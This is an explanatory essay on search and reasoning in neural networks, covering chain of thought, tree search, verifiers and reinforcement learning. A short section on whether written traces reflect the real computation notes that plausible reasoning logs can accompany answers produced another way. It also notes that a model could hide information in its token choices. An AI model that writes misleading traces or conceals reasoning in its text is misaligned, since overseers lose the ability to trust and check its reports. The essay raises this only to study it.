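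Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen-3 models closely, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was correct. When they switched off the features that represent the planned noun, "an" became less likely. Strengthening those features made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed, including in mid-sized models. Planning a line of verse requires looking more than one word ahead. In couplets, the models often picked out a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom used it to shape the words before it.

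*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme that the model would write about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

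The estimate for Gemma rests on five pairs of prompts, and the success rate varied from 40% to 90% between them. *What's the plan?* (2026) suggests that planning is more common, reporting evidence of it in rhyming and question answering across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning, since a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing its choice at the line break.

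These experiments found nothing like the competition between routes in Sokoban. Claude 3.5 Haiku had several rhymes available, but the experiments don't show that it worked out the line each would lead to and picked the best.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A network with a fixed number of layers can't search to unlimited depth, but this doesn't support the broader objection that it can't search at all. If each further move in a line depends on the one before and takes at least one more layer to work out, a 15-layer network can't follow lines of every length. In Leela, the third move matters most around layer 10, and its influence reaches the first move's square in layer 12, which leaves few layers for working out later moves. The weak results for the seventh move fit this limit.

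But each of Leela's layers processes all 64 squares in parallel with 24 attention heads, so considering a second line of play need not take more layers. The Sokoban network reduces the number of layers it needs by building routes from both ends. If a route grows by one square per layer, 20 squares take 20 layers from one end but 10 from both. A fixed number of layers can therefore fit a short search over a few candidates, with a learned evaluation at the end of each line, as in Leela's tree search.

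Running a network for longer raises the limit on depth, but this isn't always enough. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the Sokoban network on larger boards with a single long zigzag path. It solved boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 on, however many extra steps it ran, because it couldn't maintain a plan that long. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. This kept long routes stable, and the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

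Every tree search in a timed game has a limit, just as a forward pass does, whether that limit is 400 simulations or 15 layers. The difference is that someone can give the tree search more time without changing the program. Counting only search without a fixed limit as reasoning, as a defender of the boundary claim might, would exclude these tree searches too. If limited search is enough for reasoning, then some instant answers also involve reasoning, and we can't identify them by their speed.

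## Chains of thought as search written out in text

A language model's forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, but the token it produces becomes input for the next pass. A model that writes down an intermediate result can therefore continue a calculation that would not fit into one pass. The gain depends on how many steps the model writes.

### Following a long series of shuffles

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Each instruction lists, in order, the positions to take the cups from to form the new row. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 turns ABCDE into BCAED, then 1 4 3 2 5 turns BCAED into BEACD, and 5 1 2 3 4 turns BEACD into DBEAC. The problem is to determine whether the cups are back in their original order after a thousand such instructions.

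This is easy with a pencil, because you can write down the row after each instruction and then need only that row and the next instruction. A network that has to answer immediately must combine all thousand instructions within its layers. It can use fewer layers by working in parallel, since two successive shuffles are equivalent to one. Combining neighbouring pairs reduces 1,000 instructions to 500, then to 250, and to a single one after ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so any fixed number of rounds is too few for a long enough list.

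A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, a possibility that complexity theory makes precise. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve at a fixed depth for any input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer at once inside TC0. In the class NC1, depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the pairing method. The cup problem is complete for NC1, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give one for every problem in that class.

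Complexity theorists widely believe that no such solution exists, but this is an assumption. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still described strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. The conclusion that a single pass can't handle arbitrarily long shuffles depends on this assumption, but the result that a single pass stays inside TC0 doesn't.

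Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of steps to standard complexity classes.

| Steps written for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with memory that grows like log n |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, including the cup problem |
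| Polynomially many in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof of the last two rows shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine did at that step, and the transformer uses attention to look up earlier tokens and reconstruct where the machine is on its tape and what the tape contains there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can't solve anything outside P.

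Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give a construction that is easier to picture, in which a transformer evaluates a circuit one gate at a time. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the feed-forward part computes the output, and the model writes it down. The next pass reads this value as input, so it doesn't need any layers to recompute it. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any circuit with T gates.

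Under these assumptions, a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps adds nothing to what a single pass can compute. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, log₂ n steps allow only n different traces. A single pass can search these exhaustively, because a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the total length, and their constructions use simplified attention and slightly modified normalization. Li and colleagues show that with fixed precision and rounding after every addition, a single pass can do even less and, beyond some length, can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

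The results also concern how requirements grow with problem size, so we can infer little from them about a problem of a given size. If a network could carry out one round of pairing per layer, 30 layers would be enough for about a billion shuffles. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't show that training will find them.

Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on the shuffling problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote down partial results could solve the task. But the training examples with partial results also contain more information, which might have explained the benefit. To test this, the researchers trained other networks to output the same partial results without reading them back. These networks did worse on all the problems that are hard to compute in parallel, so the gain depends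 on feeding the results into later passes.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same contrast in school mathematics. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length. With written steps, five layers suffice for the expressions and four for the equations. Their trained models mostly stayed below 60% accuracy when answering directly. With enough worked examples, they learned to write complete solutions and could also solve problems longer than those in training.

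None of this is search yet. A model that writes out a thousand rows of cups follows one line of work and never considers an alternative. Under the boundary claim, it would not be reasoning, although it does something at answer time that a single pass probably can't. The written steps add serial computation, which is useful for search and for other things. Under the bound P, a trace has polynomial length and can't enumerate exponentially many candidates, so a model that searches in text has to be selective, as a chess program does.

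### Search run by an outside program

A separate program can handle the search for a language model. The model proposes steps, and the program stores them in a tree, scores them and decides where to continue. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* distinguishes several kinds of node. A node can be a partial solution, which the model extends by one step, or a complete solution, which the model rewrites to create branches. The scores can come from a model trained to judge single steps, a check of the final answer, or the language model itself.

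The survey concludes that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with tests. In these domains, researchers routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over always taking the most probable token. Tasks that combine reasoning with document retrieval often allow only partial checks, and noisy scores make the search fragile in those cases.

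Writing steps in language also makes it harder to track what a search has already tried. A chess move has one description, but a model can phrase the same step in many ways, and a program that treats each phrasing as a new branch wastes computation. *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) addresses this problem in tasks such as planning delivery routes. Its program translates each proposal into a structured action, merges proposals that mean the same thing and discards those that break a constraint, such as a load limit. It then trains the model on the best complete solution it finds, much as expert iteration does.

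Best-of-n sampling is simpler, but it depends just as much on the evaluator. In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) left a 7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only a verifier to choose among 16 of its answers. This reached 74.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, about the same as the 74.7% for models whose weights had been fine-tuned, but it requires sampling again for every problem.

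The verifier was less useful on the hardest problems, which a model trained by reinforcement learning had failed in all 16 attempts. Random sampling solved 2.7% of them, and selection by two standard kinds of learned verifier did worse, at 1.7%. Hong and colleagues' verifier, trained to estimate how much success would follow from each partial solution, reached 6.9%.

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its R1 model and gave it up. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), names two obstacles. The first is that a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every point, far more than the legal moves in a chess position. DeepSeek limited how far each node could branch, but this could trap the search in solutions that were only locally good. The second obstacle was training a value model that could judge unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search. Plain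 reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers without specifying how to search, worked much better. It raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, though researchers dispute what such training changes in the base model.

DeepSeek reported that tree search outside the model can improve answers when a good value model is available, but that it is difficult to use search to improve the model repeatedly, as AlphaGo Zero did. The difficulty seems to be mostly about evaluation. Lean checks every step in AlphaProof, and the rules of Go determine who has won, but there is no comparable way to check a half-finished argument in English.

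### Search that the model writes itself

The alternative is to have the model write the search as part of its chain of thought. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to do this in Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, a solver might first add 4 and 6, find that 10 and 9 cannot make 30, go back, subtract 4 from 9 and multiply the result by 6. The researchers made the training text from searches like this by simple hand-written solvers, including the dead ends.

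A model trained on this text solved about half of new problems, while one trained only on direct solutions, without dead ends, solved about a quarter. Training on dead ends therefore helped, presumably because the model learned how to recover from them. After further training on its own successful attempts, the search model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the hand-written solvers could solve.

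Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested external and internal search on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. They first trained a language model to predict legal moves, resulting positions and values, so that it could propose moves, work out their consequences and evaluate positions without a game engine. In external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search using the model's predictions. In internal search, the model wrote out a small tree of moves and values as text and then stated its chosen move. Both methods made the model stronger, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions per move than conventional engines do.

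The two arrangements differ in whether the model or an outside program controls the search. In a written search, no rule makes the model play the move that the search favors, so it can record a high value for one move and then play another, much as Leela's network did in the forgotten puzzles. But training can improve every part of a written search, including when to give up on a line, whereas an outside program's selection rule stays the same until someone changes it.

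### The parts of search in a real trace

The DeepSeek report prints part of a trace from R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples. For a > 1, the problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

It then interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait.", announces an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

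The generator is the model's policy, which proposes each line of algebra. The same network serves as the model of consequences, since it works out what squaring leads to, and no outside rule prevents an algebraic slip. The memory is the text itself. The evaluator is harder to identify. Something caused the model to stop at the quartic, but it had made no error and doesn't mention one in the text. It also doesn't compare a second approach with the first. It squares both sides again and arrives at the same intermediate equation.

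Another approach was available, because the quartic in x is also a quadratic in a, with the solutions a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x. Only the first is consistent with the signs of the roots when a > 1, and it gives x = (−1 + √(4a − 3))/2. A text that recorded the dead end and then a switch to this approach would contain every part of a search. The printed passage contains a generator, a memory and the decision to go back, but it looks more like a second attempt at the same approach than a choice between approaches.

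One can test whether such reconsideration helps by measuring how the chance of success changes along a trace. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, cut a small reasoning model's traces on the 2025 AIME roughly every thousand tokens, had the model continue several times from each cut, and counted how often it reached the right answer. In traces that ended correctly, this rate usually climbed towards 1 in stages, with some setbacks, while in unsuccessful traces it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections in the successful traces changed the rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal, so the word "wait" is only weak evidence that a useful step will follow.

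### When another attempt helps

A reasoning model that tries again usually has its failed attempts in context, while best-of-n starts each attempt from scratch. Wolf and colleagues asked when having the failed attempts in context is better. Their answer depends mainly on whether the model can find where an attempt first went wrong.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model chooses between two options at each step, one right and one wrong. If it picks the right one half the time, an independent attempt succeeds about once in a million. Suppose instead that after every failure the model identifies the earliest wrong step and never takes it again. There are 20 such steps, one at each point along the correct path, so it fails at most 20 times. If it can only rule out the final step of each failed attempt, it eliminates one complete sequence of steps at a time and may still need hundreds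 of thousands of attempts.

In the general theory, the base model supplies the initial probabilities. Each time the model flags a step as wrong, that step's logit (the score that determines its probability) falls by η, which multiplies its relative probability by e^(−η). The main theorem gives the number of attempts that suffice to find a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ:

T = Õ( nWm + (nW / pη) · log(1/γ) + (1/p²) · log(1/δ) )

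Here n is the maximum number of steps and W the maximum number of options at each. The model must give a correct next step a probability of at least γ at every point along a correct path. Once an error has occurred in m earlier failed attempts, the model must identify it as the earliest error with probability at least p. The notation Õ omits logarithmic factors. The number of attempts needed thus grows polynomially with solution length, whereas it can grow exponentially when attempts are independent.

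The theorem also requires that the model never resume from a line it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real models often violate this condition by looping, and that these loops account for many failed traces. The protocol also stops at the first correct solution, so it assumes that something can recognize a correct solution.

The advantage can disappear if one of the conditions fails. When the model can flag only errors in the second half of an n-step solution, its chance of getting the first step right does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution. If the flagged step comes after the actual error, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Praising steps is riskier than criticizing them in this setup, because raising the probability of a step that only looks right lowers the chance of a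 correct solution.

To test whether models can locate early errors, Wolf and colleagues inserted single errors into arithmetic chains and equation solutions and asked a model with 4 billion parameters to find the first wrong step. The model often picked the exact step and occasionally picked a much later one. This is encouraging, but an inserted arithmetic slip is probably easier to spot than a bad choice of method, which may contain no false statement.

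### Whether the text does the work

Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues at Arizona State University dispute the assumption, made in the argument so far, that written steps are a record of the computation. They argue that the intermediate tokens can improve answers without describing how the model reaches them, and that calling them "thoughts" encourages people to trust them for the wrong reasons.

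Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using training text that included a log of A* before each path. A* is a search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest estimated total length. It has exact rules, so a program could check whether a log followed them as well as whether the path was correct. Models trained on correct logs did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid log followed by a correct path.

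The researchers then paired each maze with the log from a different maze, so the log had the right form but contained nothing about the maze it was paired with. Models trained on these corrupted logs performed about as well as those trained on the correct logs, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Similarly, Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which chains of thought helped even though the worked examples in the prompt contained incorrect steps.

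*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by argument alone. It describes a chain of thought as a constraint that leads the model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, sometimes including bad reasoning. But a model can compute while imitating. The Countdown model learned by imitating searches and, after further training, solved problems that the search methods it learned from could not.

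In the maze experiment, a log unrelated to the maze can't store partial results about it, unless the model hides information in its choice of tokens. Such filler gives the network more positions to compute on in parallel but no extra depth, and Li and colleagues note that even a polynomial amount of padding would not let a single pass solve the shuffling problem. The models with corrupted logs must therefore have worked out their paths mostly inside the network. This is strong evidence that a plausible search log can accompany an answer produced another way, but not that every trace is useless, because the network could evidently solve these mazes without a meaningful log.

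In the shuffled-cups task, the networks do use the rows they write to compute the answer. Networks that produced the same rows without reading them back did worse. In an older experiment that Li and colleagues cite, replacing a chain of thought with an equally long row of dots removed its benefit. Wolf and colleagues' continuation rates also show that what a model has already written affects its chance of solving competition problems.

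The objection could still hold in a narrower form, because the information a token carries to later passes may differ from what the token means to a reader. In principle, a network could use the word "therefore" to store a digit. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought to thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, but calls making them faithful and complete a "highly nontrivial" project. The need for serial computation explains why a model would use its text, but not why the text should be readable, which probably has more to do with the human writing the model was trained on.

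For the boundary claim, a trace that looks like search is not enough evidence that the answer came from search. A researcher would need to change a written evaluation, for instance by swapping the values of two candidates, and see whether the model changes its choice. This resembles the patching experiments on Leela, except that the researcher edits the text directly.

### Pairing a model with an outside verifier

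*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes a design in which the meaning of the trace hardly matters. A language model suggests complete plans, and a separate program checks them. If a plan fails, the program reports the errors and the model tries again. In a standard planning domain where a robot arm restacks blocks, GPT-4 with this feedback found a correct plan for 82% of problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers gave the same actions and objects misleading names, it did so for only about 10%. The checker worked equally well in both versions, so the difference came from the language model, which suggested much worse plans when the words no longer matched anything familiar.

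A related study by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) replaced the checker with GPT-4's own criticism on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Performance fell sharply, partly because the model rejected correct answers. It rose considerably with a sound checker, and most of the gain remained when the checker gave no details and the model just tried again. In these tests, a reliable checker mattered more than a memory of past failures. GPT-4 predates the reasoning models, which have had far more training in correcting themselves, so its poor self-criticism may no longer be typical. The theory of repeated attempts suggests measuring how often newer models find the earliest error and how often they reject a correct step.

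An outside verifier guarantees only what it checks. A planner can confirm that every action is legal and that the plan reaches the goal, but if the description of the world is wrong, the plan may still fail. For many questions, such as whether a historical explanation is convincing, no one can write a sound checker, so the model itself or another learned scorer has to evaluate the answer.

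## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or makes existing ones likelier

A program that checks final answers is useful for training as well as for choosing among answers. A developer has a model write several solutions to each problem, grades them with the program, and adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more probable. Generating and grading several attempts is explicit search. Training on the grades amortizes that search, because the model becomes more likely to be right on its first attempt. Developers used this kind of reinforcement learning to produce R1 and many other reasoning models. It resembles expert iteration in games, with repeated sampling in place of tree search.

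Researchers disagree about what a language model gains from reinforcement learning. It might learn to solve problems that the base model, the model before this training, could not solve. Or it might only need fewer attempts at problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

### How rewards change probabilities

A widely used training algorithm called GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage

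Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ_r + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ_r the standard deviation, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less so. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0, and the rewards leave the weights unchanged. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the very problems on which the model most needs to learn something new. A model with a 2% chance per attempt gets at least one success in about 15% of groups of eight. With a chance of one in 10,000, it gets one in about one group in 1,250.

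Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

E_x∼π [r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the policy that maximizes this:

π*(x) = π_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). For β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, which raises a probability of 2% to 75%. Correct solutions keep their relative probabilities, so if the base model writes one of them ten times as often as another, the trained model does too.

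If the base model never produces an answer x, then π_base(x) = 0, so π*(x) is also 0, however high the reward. This rules out very little, because a language model gives every token some probability. With β = 0.02, the formula would make even a one-in-a-trillion solution almost certain. The practical limit comes from sampling, because training can only reward attempts that the model actually makes, and it would practically never make that one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that finite sampling can even narrow the range of answers seen during training. A correct solution that happens not to be sampled receives no reward and loses probability as others gain it.

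### Giving the base model more attempts

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

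Training can raise accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256). Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 75% but lowers the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to about 38%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to about 51%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1) across mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and usually overtook the trained models after that. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new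 ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 fell on both. But on an easier set of 500 problems, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared stayed slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts.

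The overlap between the problems each model solved is better evidence than the averages. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

The base model could have solved some AIME problems by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand. Setting aside one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five of the six problems that the base model had solved and four of the six that the trained model had solved. The curves look the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a solution has to pass a set of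 tests. The claim that the trained model's reasoning paths all exist in the base model is less well supported, because it rests partly on the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's text, which the researchers measured on only two problems.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though this is less striking because it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at them.

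AlphaGo Zero kept improving from random play, while language models trained with reinforcement learning seem to stay close to where they began. Yue and colleagues suggest that the space of possible texts is too large to explore from scratch, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensibly. Most departures from that model's usual output are nonsense and earn no reward, which keeps the model close to it.

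### New solutions after longer training

In other experiments, models learned to solve problems they could not solve before. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the ProRL project trained its model for much longer than usual, and the model kept solving more problems on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but reached a plateau on others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes long stretches of training with almost no reward, followed by a sudden rise to near-complete success. This happened with two families of models, on tasks ranging from program puzzles to simulations of bouncing balls. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures.

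*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of how a model can improve on problems that give it no reward. In this theory, shorter problems keep improving the features that longer ones need. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. The model then solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts and has a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If the training set also contains easier problems that need only one of the steps, rewards on those could raise the success rate of each step to 50%. The model would then solve the hard problem in one attempt in four, without ever having been rewarded for solving it. Training would only have made existing steps likelier, but the complete solution would be new for practical purposes.

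What reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the strategies a model already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to solve synthetic arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by choosing between the two at random. Reinforcement learning then helped the models that knew one strategy to solve longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The model that knew both learned to use each where it worked. It did better because its earlier training had given it both strategies, and reinforcement learning did not teach the other models the one they lacked.

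Training on a teacher's solutions can add solutions that reinforcement learning alone does not. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model distilled from R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k they tested. Both results indicate that the limit comes from the attempts available for training rather than from what the network can learn.

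### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely, a program should be able to get the same effect by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the base model's probability for each complete text to a power α and rescaling:

p_α(x) ∝ p(x)^α, with α = 4 in most tests

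Sharpening whole texts differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, which applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open with A (40%) or B (60%). A leads to a single continuation, while B leads to three equally likely ones, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it opens with A only 31% of the time. Sharpening whole texts weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so it opens with A 57% of the time, because it accounts for how each opening's probability is divided among its continuations.

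Nobody can compute p_α for all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program picks a random position in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It repeats this as the text grows, which uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The results below are for a language model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters.

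| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The sharpened base model came close to the trained model in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain in mathematics. The method is also a form of explicit search, but like beam search, it evaluates candidates only by the model's own probabilities, so it can't detect when a probable answer is wrong.

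Talwar and colleagues accept that such methods raise accuracy but question the explanation. They found that Karan and Du's sampler behaves like a hill climber: it keeps almost any rewrite with a higher probability and seldom moves to a different kind of solution. A later sampler for the same target ended up with only a few distinct texts. It raised a base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 39.0% to 70.6%, but a simple procedure that does not target p_α reached 70.0% by extending 16 texts in parallel and regularly copying the four most probable.

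They then trained a model to match p_α much more closely, which should have worked best if the gains came from p_α itself. It did for a model already trained to follow instructions, whose score rose from 73.1% to 78.4%. But the base model collapsed into very short answers, because every extra token lowers a text's probability and p_α magnifies the difference. The cruder samplers avoid this collapse because they match p_α less closely.

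A mild version of the same training, with α = 1.5, improved pass@k at large k. Making likely texts more likely can therefore lead the model to produce solutions that it rarely produced before, at least when the training is not too strong.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations on a single pair of models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and gave both versions the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed only how the base model generated text, without changing its weights.

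| Change to the base model's output | Correct attempts | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpened sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | none |
| Force "Wait" at certain headings | 4.48% | none |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |

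In the last method, both models predict each next token from the text written so far. The base model samples the token as usual unless the two models' most probable tokens differ, in which case the program inserts the trained model's. This happened at about 4% of positions, or some 250 tokens in an average response. The responses nevertheless averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. Each inserted token changes the text from which the base model continues.

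All of these responses began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. The opening helps by itself, but the later choices added another 5.2 points. Most of these later choices look unremarkable. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording and only 2.6% were openings or signs of reconsideration such as "Wait". Forcing "Wait" by rule did harm, and after an "Alright" opening it cut accuracy to 0.26%. The trained model uses "Wait" about six times per response, so its skill must lie in where it places the word. The researchers suggest that training may have made the model better at detecting when a solution has gone wrong.

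Sharpened sampling in its full form also failed to improve consistently on always taking the most probable token on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three pairs of models, while borrowed tokens recovered at least 86%. The sampler may be part of the problem, since on AIME it nearly doubled the share of responses that became repetitive or didn't reach an answer within the 8,192-token limit. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) rewrite responses from points where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises, such as the choice of a proof strategy. They report better results than reinforcement learning, including on the 2026 AIME problems. The failure of one sampler therefore doesn't show that the base model's own probabilities are useless on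 hard problems.

The experiment with borrowed tokens makes it harder to say what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. If the base model would have picked each of the 250 tokens half the time, it would pick all of them about once in 10^75 attempts. Most of these tokens affected only the wording, so a great many other combinations would have worked as well. Still, a solution can consist of individually likely steps and be one the base model will never write. Whether the model can solve the problem in a realistic number of attempts depends only on the total probability of all correct solutions.

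Zhang and colleagues also measured pass@256. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model with tokens borrowed from the trained model solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Choosing the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.5%, so the benefit comes from mixing within a response. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of its token choices. Its responses are less varied than the combination's, but the experiment doesn't show that this causes the gap. The researchers don't conclude that training created new solutions, because the combination runs both models at every step and is a different system from either.

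### Learning how to ask questions

Reinforcement learning can also amortize a search over questions. In Twenty Questions, a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. With 200 equally likely animals, a question that splits them in half yields one bit of information, while asking whether the target is one particular animal yields about 0.05 bits on average. A program can pick good questions by generating candidates and estimating how much each would reveal, but it must repeat the calculation every turn.

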